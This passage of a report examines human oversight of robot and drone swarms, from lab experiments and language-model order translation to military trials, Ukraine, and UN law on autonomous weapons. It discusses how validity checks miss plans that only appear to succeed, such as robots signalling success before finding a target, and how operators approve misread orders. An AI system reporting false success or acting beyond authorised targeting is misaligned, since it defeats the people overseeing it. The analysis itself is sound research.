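The advice to wait does not apply to every order. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, "stop" turned off the motors, so the robots had nothing to agree on and delaying the order had no benefit. An officer calling off an attack should not have to wait for the swarm to settle, and designers can avoid that delay by making urgent orders work without coordination between the robots.

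### How much influence to give the operator

In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested how strongly a swarm should respond when a person intervenes. They used 100 simulated robots that behaved like honeybees looking for a nest. The robots explored, returned to a hub, "danced" to recruit others to a good site, and moved once they all agreed. The task was to pick the best site within about 16 minutes. Without human intervention, the swarm did this 34 per cent of the time.

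Thirty-six people, 30 of them students, each supervised three missions and tried to help the swarm choose the best site by placing beacons that attracted robots. A third of the participants could have eight beacons active at once, and a third could have only one. The rest had one beacon and software that limited how many robots would respond to it. Their map was sometimes correct, sometimes lacked the best site, and sometimes showed the wrong quality for the sites. The table gives the number of missions, out of 12, in which the swarm chose the best site.

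| | Correct map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| One beacon with limiting software | 9 | 4 | 5 |

People helped overall, since the swarm chose the best site in 65 of the 108 missions, or 60 per cent. The influence they needed seems to have depended on the map. Eight beacons let people send robots to check a bad map, but when the map was correct, extra beacons did harm, and in four of the six failures the swarm never reached a decision. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people could prevent a decision by placing beacons continually, which is the same problem as giving orders too often.

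These numbers are small. In the statistical test, the effect of influence depended on the quality of the information, but neither the gap between 11 and 6 with a correct map nor the gap between 11 and 7 with wrong qualities was significant by itself.

Ashcraft and colleagues first tested the limiting software with simulated operators. With the better of these, the swarm chose the best site in 63 per cent of missions, against 46 and 42 per cent without the software. With real people, the software came last, at 50 per cent. The simulated operators followed fixed rules about where to put beacons. Real people needed enough influence to break a tie when the robots split between two similar sites, but the software limited their influence too much for that. A developer who tests a swarm's controls only with simulated operators could therefore overestimate how well the controls work with real people.

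Strong influence is also dangerous because a swarm that obeys promptly will promptly obey bad orders too. In a separate simulation, an operator who knew about a good site but not about the traps around it kept sending robots there. The swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80 per cent with strong ones.

### Seeing what the swarm is doing

All this assumes that the operator can tell what the swarm is doing. The predictive display in the 2012 experiment used each robot's speed and heading to draw a shadow where the robot would be when the next order took effect, if it kept moving in a straight line. This restored most of the performance lost to the delay. Straight-line prediction suits robots that flock across an open field, but an officer could not use it to predict which of three buildings a swarm was about to enter.

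Another option is to show operators less detail. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on heat maps and other displays that show the swarm as a whole. These displays can reduce workload, but not everyone prefers them, and operators often still need to look at individual robots, for instance to diagnose a fault. Control by density has the same drawback.

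In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) derived ten design principles from the literature and used them to design a tablet display. The display showed every robot on a map, marked trapped robots in yellow and disabled ones in light blue, and sent alerts about hazards. Thirty-one people used it to help 20 simulated robots find a target. They could mark areas for the robots to avoid, or swipe the screen to push nearby robots in some direction. More than half the robots reached the target in nearly 67 per cent of the tasks, and more than half survived in nearly 94 per cent.

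Those figures are hard to interpret because the robots also searched by themselves, and there was no other interface or unaided swarm to compare them with. Wattearachchi and colleagues left out the option of selecting a single robot because it is difficult to tap one when several are close together. The claim that a person cannot control an individual robot in a swarm may sometimes be true only because a fingertip is too large to pick out one robot on a screen, a problem a designer could solve with a list of robots beside the map.

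Much less is known about displays that explain the swarm's planned actions or level of confidence. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on using swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, and whether operators can contest and override its decisions. It lists how to present confidence scores as an open research question. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a 2023 review of the human-factors literature, also found that the necessary pieces were only "beginning to take shape".

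### Workload, boredom and trust

Researchers do not agree on how many robots one person can supervise. In the honeybee experiment, one person supervised 100, while a study cited in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that performance got worse beyond about three. Much of the difference depends on whether the task requires attention to each robot.

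Kolling and colleagues point out that in realistic tasks, people usually split a swarm into groups and then have to look after each one. An order can take the same effort for ten robots as for a thousand, but only while the swarm stays together. If the groups also get in one another's way, the effort grows faster than the number of groups.

Swarms also change size during a mission as robots fail or join. Hunt and colleagues studied how this affects the person watching, in experiments with 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched a series of seven-second clips in which drones in four colours flew across a map and one of them vanished. They then named the missing drone's colour and rated their mental workload from one to seven. In one study, with 16 people, the swarm had 4 to 20 drones and changed by no more than two between clips. In the other, with 18 people, it had 8 to 24 drones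 and changed by up to 16.

After a small decrease in swarm size, people tended to report at least as much workload as when the size had stayed the same, as though they were still affected by the harder clip. After a small increase, they reported no more than when the size had stayed the same. These differences shrank or disappeared when the size changed by eight or more drones, but accuracy then fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. Some participants said they felt panicked when many more drones appeared.

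Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could add robots gradually, and perhaps use a large change to give the operator a mental fresh start. The second idea seems premature, because they call the results of the first study "modest but promising" and an officer losing drones to enemy fire cannot choose how many to lose. They also point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, which would leave people to assign tasks and deal with new problems. Those jobs may tire people quite differently than monitoring does.

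Boredom is harder to study because it takes time to develop. Hunt and colleagues note that too little work can make people less vigilant, but a seven-second clip is too short to bore anyone, and even the honeybee missions lasted only about 16 minutes. A swarm that guards a perimeter all night would be a better test, because the operator might have nothing to do for six hours and then have a minute to decide whether the people at the fence are soldiers.

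*Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) cites one attempt to model people's trust in swarms with different levels of autonomy and another to estimate trust from brain signals. For oversight, how much people trust a swarm matters less than whether they trust the right thing. The honeybee experiment offers a hint. When the map showed wrong qualities, people with eight beacons still found the best site in 11 missions out of 12, so most of them must have believed the robots' reports over the map. People with less influence found it less often, perhaps because they had fewer chances to check. None of these experiments shows how trust changes as a swarm grows.

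### Language models as translators of orders

Since about 2024, researchers have been using language models to turn spoken or written orders into instructions for a swarm. *LLM2Swarm* (2024) warned that there was "no guarantee that the swarm will behave as intended", because a model's answers vary. Much of the work since then has focused on checking those answers before the robots act on them.

In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) built a system that translates an order into English, filters out unsafe requests, and has a language model write a behaviour tree, a branching plan of actions and conditions. A conventional program then rejects any plan that is badly formed or contains an action outside an approved list. The models were small enough to run on modest hardware. Before extra training, the best of them produced no valid plans on 50 test orders unless the prompt included examples.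 After extra training on 2,063 artificial examples, it produced valid plans 72 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent when the prompt also contained two worked examples.

The rejected plans contained explanations as well as code, had broken formatting, lacked a required part, or used actions the robots did not have. Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and the program catches them anyway. The program cannot catch a valid plan that does the wrong thing. One test order was for the robots to wander until they detected a target, approach it, and turn red to signal success. A plan that made them turn red first would pass the check, because it uses only actions the robots have, and anyone watching would think they had found the target. Majeed and Majid accept that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient.

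One such misreading appears in Eumi, Abbass and Marcus's *SwarmChat* (2025), a system that takes typed, spoken or manual commands for a few small robots. In one test the order was "run right". One part of the system prepared to execute "run right", but the part meant to recognise the user's intent returned "Patrol mode activated". The user commented "good". The results table lists the user's satisfaction as medium, but the system calculates that rating with a formula. This single line from a preliminary test shows that a person can approve of a system that has misunderstood them, though it does not show how often people overlook such errors.

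This matters because the usual safeguard is to ask a person to approve the plan. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a "propose-and-confirm" design in which nothing happens until the operator agrees. It concludes that this completely removes the risk of the model's errors during execution, but that would be true only if the operator noticed every error.

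Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on what the human check adds. They wrote a mission's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and timing, such as "rescue the injured before putting out small fires". A language model filled in the steps within those rules, and a scheduler assigned the steps to robots. In simulated emergencies at a chemical plant, the system completed 96 per cent of its tasks, against 76 per cent for the best competing system. The competing systems put steps in the wrong order, chose unsuitable steps or assigned them to the wrong robots.

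Chen and colleagues then had 18 volunteers plan with and without the system. With it, average plan quality rose from 7.9 to 9.0, and the time non-experts needed to make a plan fell from 101 seconds to 48. Only three of the volunteers were experts, and they intervened more often than the others and ended up with better plans, scoring 9.8 against 9.0. In a separate test, removing the human check lowered plan quality from 9.8 to 5.9.

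So people improve the plans, probably more if they know the subject. But a quality score does not measure how many bad plans they approve. To measure that, an experimenter would have to plant errors in the plans, including plausible ones, and count how many the participants approved.

The check also takes effort. In the main simulation by Chen and colleagues, which had 40 robots and lasted 11 minutes, the operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds. Yet they describe the operator's involvement as sparse, and report 77 per cent fewer interventions than with manual planning. In their detailed results, the measure of physiological stress fell by about 11 per cent. Their summary claims a 49 per cent reduction, but that figure comes from the workload questionnaire.

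A repeat of the test used real robots on a model industrial site of 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes, but three operators were supervising eight robots, and each intervened 16 times. The planning was impressive, but this is far from one person commanding a hundred drones.

### From students to crews

Experiments like these are good at isolating mechanisms. They can show, outside combat, that a ten-second delay makes people give fewer orders, or that frequent orders can keep a swarm from reaching a decision. They are also good at comparing two interfaces on the same task, though the ranking may change with the user. Walker and colleagues gave their participants ten minutes of training. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the success rate rose from 59 to 78 and then 88 per cent as people got more practice, a bigger change than many differences between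 interfaces. A trained crew might do well with controls that students struggle to use, such as beacons.

The surroundings are artificial too, and a research project on *human swarm interaction* at THI, a German university of applied sciences, lists unrealistic simulations among the field's main problems. Most of these tasks also lack an enemy. In *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*, Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues found that earlier test environments were not particularly dynamic, and built a game in which two players try to surround each other's robots. A captured robot changes sides at once, so both swarms keep growing and shrinking. The game adds an opponent who adapts, but the players are still in no danger. Field exercises such as OFFSET's, where researchers measured operators' workload with real robots, come closer to military conditions.

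Participants in these experiments herded animals, looked for coloured targets, chose nests and put out fires. They lost points for mistakes, and none of them had to decide whether to kill someone. People may check a plan more carefully when lives depend on it, or less carefully when they are exhausted and under fire, and these experiments cannot show which is true.

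## Swarms in field trials and in war

Field trials replace simulated robots with real ones, which run out of battery, lose radio contact and have to be launched. Most trials have no real enemy, but they show what one person can direct outside simulation and how many other people have to help.

### Perdix and the called play

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Each drone weighed 290 grams and could fly for at least 20 minutes. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office ran the trial. One of its first Perdix swarms, flown in Alaska the year before, had 20 drones.

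People chose the task and the place. In a transcript of a CBS television report on Cockatoo, people on the ground tell the swarm to patrol three square miles. William Roper, the office's director, put it more simply in CBS News' *Preview* of the report: "as a team go fly down the road". The drones worked out the rest among themselves, communicating many times a second, so they needed a box of airspace instead of individual flight plans.

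The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* compares the operator to a sports coach who calls "plays", such as watching a field. The drones decide how to run a play but cannot switch to another, which is supposed to let operators predict the swarm's behaviour without micromanaging it. They can predict what the swarm will do as a whole, but not how each drone will move. An operator who tells the drones to watch a field knows that they won't leave to follow a road, but not which of them will pass over a farmhouse there, or when.

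The swarm had no leader. According to the Department of Defense, every drone communicated with every other, which let the group adjust as drones joined or dropped out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD's Pathfinder to Progressive Projects* describes one test of this, in which the swarm had to recognise a returning drone and give it a part in the mission again. But 103 drones make 5,253 pairs, and keeping every pair in touch is demanding, as Phillips and colleagues found outdoors with only eight drones.

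Roper told the magazine that the real objective was software that allows the swarm "to work as a team without us telling it what to do". Taken literally, this is wrong, because people had told the drones what to do, though not how to do it.

He also stressed that people would always be "in the loop" in the department's future networks. The phrase usually means that a weapon uses force only when a person authorises it. The China Lake trial could not test that promise because the drones were patrolling and had nobody to attack.

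The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* criticised CBS for not consulting experts who earn no money from the Pentagon or its programmes. The criticism is fair, because Roper was judging his own project when he said that everything "appeared to work according to plan". A demonstration can show that 103 drones flew together once, in conditions the organisers chose. An outsider would need a record of every attempt, including the failures, to judge how reliable the swarm was.

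### Fifty aircraft, two operators and a large crew

A team at the US Naval Postgraduate School had already flown 50 larger drones at once, and published far more about how it did so. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes aircraft with a wingspan of 1.45 metres, built mostly from hobby parts to keep the cost of each below about $1,000.

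Chung and colleagues write that they "command the 'swarm,' not individual aircraft". The "overall intent" was often sent in a single broadcast to many or all of the aircraft, which then had to negotiate who would do what. This is close to what advocates of commanding through intent have in mind, but "intent" means much less here than it does in mission command. Chung and colleagues give following a leader and searching as a swarm as examples of behaviours. A message that starts a search does not include the reason for it, and the aircraft could not have used that information anyway.

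On each aircraft, an ordinary autopilot flew to the next point on the route, and a second computer, about as powerful as a smartphone, chose that point. Chung and colleagues compare this to moving a carrot in front of a rabbit. The second computer received the other aircraft's positions ten times a second and estimated where they all were. It also prevented conflicting behaviours from running at the same time. If it detected an unexpected or potentially unsafe state, it switched off the swarm behaviours and sent the aircraft to circle somewhere safe.

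In the team's earlier experiments with conventional displays, people had become overloaded and tired, and could not manage more than five or six aircraft. The usual remedy is to add operators and give each five to ten aircraft, but then the crew grows with the swarm. Chung and colleagues divided the work by function instead. A "swarm operator" ran the swarm's behaviours, while a "swarm monitor" watched the health of the aircraft. Scharre had suggested a similar division in 2015.

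Two people could manage 50 aircraft this way. But neither job, as Chung and colleagues describe it, includes checking whether the swarm is achieving what the commander wanted, and aircraft that are all working properly can still be looking in the wrong place.

Those two people were also a small part of the crew. Technicians inspected each aircraft, tested its controls and radios, and loaded its software. Others launched the aircraft and collected them after landing. The researchers had learned to prepare four aircraft for every three they expected to fly, so to fly 50 they needed to prepare 67. Even at 20 minutes per aircraft, which is quick, a single team of technicians would have needed over 22 hours. The researchers cut this to just under four hours by running three stations in parallel and shortening the checks to less than ten minutes per aircraft.

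Launching was another problem because the batteries lasted about 50 minutes. At 30 seconds per launch, the first aircraft would have used half its battery before the last one took off, so the team built a robotic launcher that could release one nearly every three seconds. Reports that one or two people controlled a large swarm may leave out the people who prepared it.

The flights are also a counterexample to the claim that nobody can control an individual robot in a swarm. Each aircraft carried three radios. The main one linked it to the other aircraft and the ground. The other two let a person fly it by hand or communicate directly with its autopilot, and the team reserved them for debugging and emergencies. An armed force might hesitate to copy this, because extra radios add weight and give an enemy something else to attack.

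### From CODE to OFFSET

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) was arguably a swarm project under the UNIDIR working definition, although its manager disagreed. In CODE, a person approved or rejected the aircraft's plan. A search limited to projects with "swarm" in the name would miss both the programme and this practice.

Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes two earlier US Navy programmes, SWARM and LOCUST. SWARM involved about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and LOCUST used choreographed manoeuvres. Choreography can look impressive from the ground, but it leaves the machines little to decide among themselves.

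DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed for swarms of about 250 robots. It invited short projects on six themes, including human-swarm teaming, tactics and autonomy. At the sixth field experiment, according to DARPA (2021), one company showed "drone carrier" units that could automatically launch, recover and recharge up to 80 drones. Such equipment could reduce the crew needed to run a swarm, which matters at least as much as giving the operator a better screen.

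Popular Science's *How one person can control a swarm of 130 robots* describes how one OFFSET team kept track of its machines. Each robot had a cellular modem, and the team put up its own cell tower so the robots could communicate with one another and the operator. The robots' positions also went to an app that soldiers use to share information on their phones. Safety spotters on the range watched for hazards and for drones that had flown off, and their phones vibrated if a robot came too close. Clark, a member of the team, said it was "too hard to track all of them in the air at the same time".

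One person gave the orders while several spotters kept watch. The spotters did not need to understand the whole swarm, because the app warned them only about nearby robots. Laboratory researchers have mostly tried to summarise a swarm for a single operator, but it may sometimes be easier to divide the watching among people who each see a small part. Clark called the spotters a convenience for the exercise. In a city at war they would be hard to replace, and so would the cell tower, which an enemy could jam or destroy.

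### Orders in plain language

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes it as a layer that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". The unit, which buys commercial technology for the US armed forces, ran the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group took over much of an earlier effort to buy thousands of drones quickly. Defense One explains that buying drones is of limited use to commanders who cannot spare a soldier to operate each one.

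Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted people to command through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" rather than by clicking through menus. This differs clearly from Perdix's plays and the Naval Postgraduate School's playbooks. Some form of menu may remain, though, because software can turn a spoken order into a choice from a list of approved actions, as CommandSwarm did.

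Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One is to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation. This order specifies which five vehicles to move and where to put them, so it is much closer to old-fashioned control than to a statement of intent.

The other order tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It contains a limit, a priority and a condition, much as Donovan wanted, but it does not define a threat or tell the vehicles what to do about one. A sergeant would probably know from the briefing whether a fishing boat counts, but someone would have to give the software a definition before the vehicles lost contact.

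Under the guidance, the software must work with an unreliable connection and may eventually have to work with none. It must also show operators accurately which vehicles they can reach and what those vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This matters because a map can mislead. Suppose it shows ten robot boats outside a harbour, but the last reports from three of them are four minutes old. An officer who orders all ten to stop will see the order go out and may assume that all ten have stopped.

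A good display would mark the three boats as out of contact and estimate where they are. But it could not meet Donovan's requirement that the person always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", because nobody can know what a boat is doing while it cannot report. At best, the officer can know what the boat's software will do in the situations its designers foresaw.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries the department's statement of 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced. Max Strasiser, a senior Navy SEAL who helps run the department's work on uncrewed systems, says in the statement that the Orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and that industry is building tools to cut the operator's workload. The statement gives no figures for workload, the number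 of vehicles one person directed or how often the software misunderstood an order. The department promised to publish the results when the challenge ends. Until then, the statement is good evidence of the department's aims but very weak evidence of what the software can do.

### Translating an order and carrying it out

The competition was to run for about six months. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, it had five stages, beginning with software development, and the later ones included finding targets and ultimately attacking them. Several defence officials were uneasy about generative AI in weapons and wanted it only to translate commands, not to control the drones' behaviour.

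OpenAI took part on roughly those terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that it partnered with two defence companies the Pentagon had selected. Its technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. One bid came from a group led by the software company Applied Intuition, and DroneDJ (2026) reports that OpenAI's part in it was called "mission control".

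Other AI companies made different choices:

- SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered the contest too, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reports, and according to The Decoder they were working on the whole project.
- Google submitted a successful proposal but withdrew on 11 February, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).
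- Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports.

Most of this comes from anonymous sources. They may well be right about who took part, but they were describing plans, so their accounts cannot show where translating an order would end and carrying it out would begin in a finished product.

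That line is hard to draw in any case. Suppose an officer tells a group of ground robots to watch a crossroads and stop anyone coming through. "Stop" could mean block the road, issue a warning or open fire. The software that translates the order into instructions has to pick one of these meanings or ask the officer. If it picks the wrong one, the robots may attack someone, even though the software has no authority over targets and the rest of the system works correctly.

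Limiting a language model to translation still removes a good deal of risk, because the model cannot react to what the robots detect and an officer can read its translation before the robots move. This check is weaker when the officer has to give a new order by voice during a fight, which is the situation that makes voice control attractive.

### Who picked the tanks

The day after the Orchestrator announcement, the Pentagon released a video of a smaller test called Swarm Forge. Four drones took off on 8 January. One acted as the leader, and the other three struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously.

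Accounts of who chose the targets differ. The video's narrator said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit" and the followers would then attack. But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both could be true if the operator marked three tanks on a screen and the leader drone then had to find them. The accounts could also describe very different weapons, since the narrator's may mean that a person decides only where to send the drones and not what they destroy.

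The video lasts less than a minute and a half and cannot settle the matter, because the explosion of a tank looks the same whether the operator or the drones chose it as a target. Someone would have to publish what the operator saw and entered, and what the drones would have done if a fourth vehicle had been parked beside the tanks.

The three trials with the most detail on who decided what compare as follows.

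| | What people decided | What the software decided | Words for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix | The play and the area | How to run the play, and how to adjust when drones joined or left | Operators "call plays" |
| Naval Postgraduate School | Which behaviour each group of aircraft should perform | Each aircraft's role and route | People "command the 'swarm'" |
| Swarm Forge | The targets, according to Auterion | The details of the attack | One drone is the "leader" |

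Nobody describing these swarms seems to have avoided the word "control". The fact sheet on Perdix has a section headed "How are they controlled?", and Chung and colleagues call the programs that run the aircraft's behaviours "controllers". In its November statement, the department promises "greater speed, flexibility and control", and the headline, as Newsroom America printed it, also includes "command". In Britain, Janes watched a demonstration in which operators in a shipping container used Applied Intuition's software to "direct and control" one or more swarms.

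These few examples suggest that swarm projects do not generally avoid the older vocabulary, although press officers or journalists chose some of the words. The American software was called an "orchestrator", but its sponsors still described the operator's role as commanding.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave "command" another use when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the department hopes to establish by 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that a four-star commander will lead it. Hegseth also announced new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. This is slightly at odds with the Orchestrator, which is supposed to let an ordinary member of the armed forces direct a fleet without special training. The experience of the Naval Postgraduate School suggests that the specialists will be necessary,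 even if other people give the orders.

### Many drones in Ukraine

Defense One reports that Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025 and that those units use one operator per drone. Fifty drones over a Ukrainian town may therefore be flying fifty separate missions, or one mission that fifty people coordinate by radio, but in either case the drones do not divide the work among themselves.

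*Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, gives the clearest account of how people and machines divide the work on the Ukrainian front. In most systems there, an operator either authorises each use of force or supervises the system and can override it. Software mainly helps drones to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and steer themselves over the last part of an attack. A person has normally picked the target by then, but if jamming has cut the link, that person can't call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

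Some military robots that sound autonomous are remotely controlled. In late 2025, Ukrainian armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in a row, which officials called a first in modern warfare. People operated them from safe locations, and the robots needed reloading every 48 hours. Keeping soldiers out of the trenches was an important achievement, but it depended on teleoperation, which swarm developers want to stop relying on.

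The Octopus interceptor detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without waiting for a person to approve each interception. The case for this is strong when dozens of drones arrive together, because some might get through and hit a block of flats if a person had to approve every shot. People still write the rules of engagement beforehand and supervise the system.

Octopus also shows that swarming is distinct from autonomous attack. An interceptor can attack without human approval and without coordinating with any other drone, while the Perdix drones communicated with one another constantly but attacked nothing. Knowing that a weapon is a swarm is therefore not enough to determine whether a person approves its strikes.

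People can lose influence over strikes even when they approve each one. Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week. The software does not fire weapons; people check the targets and decide which are worth the ammunition. At that maximum rate, a new target appears about every 50 seconds. Twenty people on duty would have nearly 17 minutes for each target, while two would have less than two minutes. If all the robots in a swarm sent their finds to one officer, that officer would likewise have less time for each as the number of finds grew.

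The Cipher Brief article warns that tired analysts may start to approve whatever the software recommends. It calls the decline of human oversight a "systemic reality of modern combat" and presents Ukraine as empirical evidence for it. That claim goes further than the article's evidence, which shows how many targets there are and why people might stop checking them, but not how often Ukrainian analysts reject a target or how many mistakes they miss. Ukraine's armed forces may have such figures, but would have good reason to keep them secret during a war.

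Ukraine is under pressure to hand more of its drone operators' work to software. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, after a Russian unit began hunting them behind the front. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The near-term plan is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the eventual goal is full autonomy. Moving the operators keeps people in charge of each drone but makes them more dependent on the communications link. Where that link fails, commanders will have to choose between losing the drone and letting it continue without an operator.

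Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's ambassador in London and its former commander-in-chief, expects robots to fight soon in large, AI-powered swarms. But in early 2026, TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* described true military swarming as still largely unproven in combat.

Footage of a mass attack does not show whether the drones coordinated. The best evidence of coordination would be a case in which the enemy shot down one drone and another took over its task without an order from anyone. A report of such a case would be much more useful if it also gave the name or rank of whoever chose the target and described what the remaining drones did after losing contact.

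## What human oversight of a swarm requires in law and policy

A swarm's behaviour after it loses contact matters to lawyers as well as commanders. Suppose an officer orders twenty armed drones to guard a stretch of road from two o'clock until three, and to destroy any enemy armoured vehicle that enters it. At ten past two, jamming cuts the officer's link to the drones, which can still communicate with one another. For the next fifty minutes, nobody can watch them or call them off.

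International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies to this order as it does to any other. People who plan or decide on an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians and take precautions to limit civilian harm, which must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post on the law-of-war site of the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, Michael Carey of the American Society for AI points out that a commander who uses an autonomous system is using a weapon. The commander and the state therefore keep all these duties. The dispute is about how much a person must know before launching such a weapon and how much they must still be able to do afterwards.

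### Control, judgment and the words in between

The International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Verbruggen found that scholars use the phrase to mean at least four things: whether a person is in, on or out of the decision loop; the stages of an attack at which people can step in; a legal mechanism for keeping people responsible; and a design principle for keeping them morally responsible.

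Each leads to a different conclusion about the swarm on the road. After ten past two, nobody is in the loop or even supervising the swarm. People chose the road, the type of target and the hour, so they were involved in the planning but not in any attack that follows. In principle, the officer who gave the order is legally answerable for it. Whether the officer is morally responsible depends on how well they understood what the drones would do on their own.

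The United States prefers a looser phrase. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People can exercise judgment well before an attack. An officer who checked that civilians had left the area, and chose an hour because the road would stay empty that long, has arguably met this standard even though the link failed. But the directive also calls for a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or seek new instructions. A swarm without a link cannot receive new instructions, so it would have to break off if it could not stay within those limits.

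The 2023 directive is under revision. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays The Washington Post's findings. No replacement seems to have appeared since, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force.

Diplomats have looked for wording between the two. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by the chair of the UN talks. Both camps seem to get something from the phrase. Matching supervision to context also makes sense for a swarm, because an empty road needs less supervision than a busy one, but after ten past two the officer can no longer see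 which kind of road it is.

The negotiators did not share the swarm developers' reported dislike of "command and control" either. *Box V* (2026), a statement the Stop Killer Robots campaign delivered in Geneva in March, refers to a draft paragraph on a "chain of human command and control". The campaign welcomed the draft's recognition that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

### The UN talks in 2026

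The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group met in March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September, when it adopted its report.

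The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without an operator stepping in. The lawyer Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair thought the new wording meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another machine validate it and a third attack, and these roles can change with the situation.

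Sari was writing about networks in general, but this is also a fair description of a swarm. Under the new wording, the weapon could be all twenty drones together, including any that carry only a camera. States might then have to review the unarmed drones as parts of a weapon, although Sari says it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

The definition also depends on what a system is capable of. If the drones can attack without their officer's approval, the swarm seems to meet the definition from takeoff, even while the link works and the officer is approving every strike. This is sensible, since the officer cannot know when jamming will start. But it would put a swarm whose operator approves nearly all its attacks in the same category as one that always attacks without approval.

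The experts agreed on much less about what people must do. According to Tan, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards on the last day. One would have required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and another would have required people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The meeting was closed, and each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, so smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, also reports that the text lost wording on human control.

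These were probably the two most important safeguards for swarms. Predictability is the hardest property to promise in a swarm with emergent behaviour, and the drones on the road could not have met a requirement for human review after the first ten minutes. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the remaining text good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

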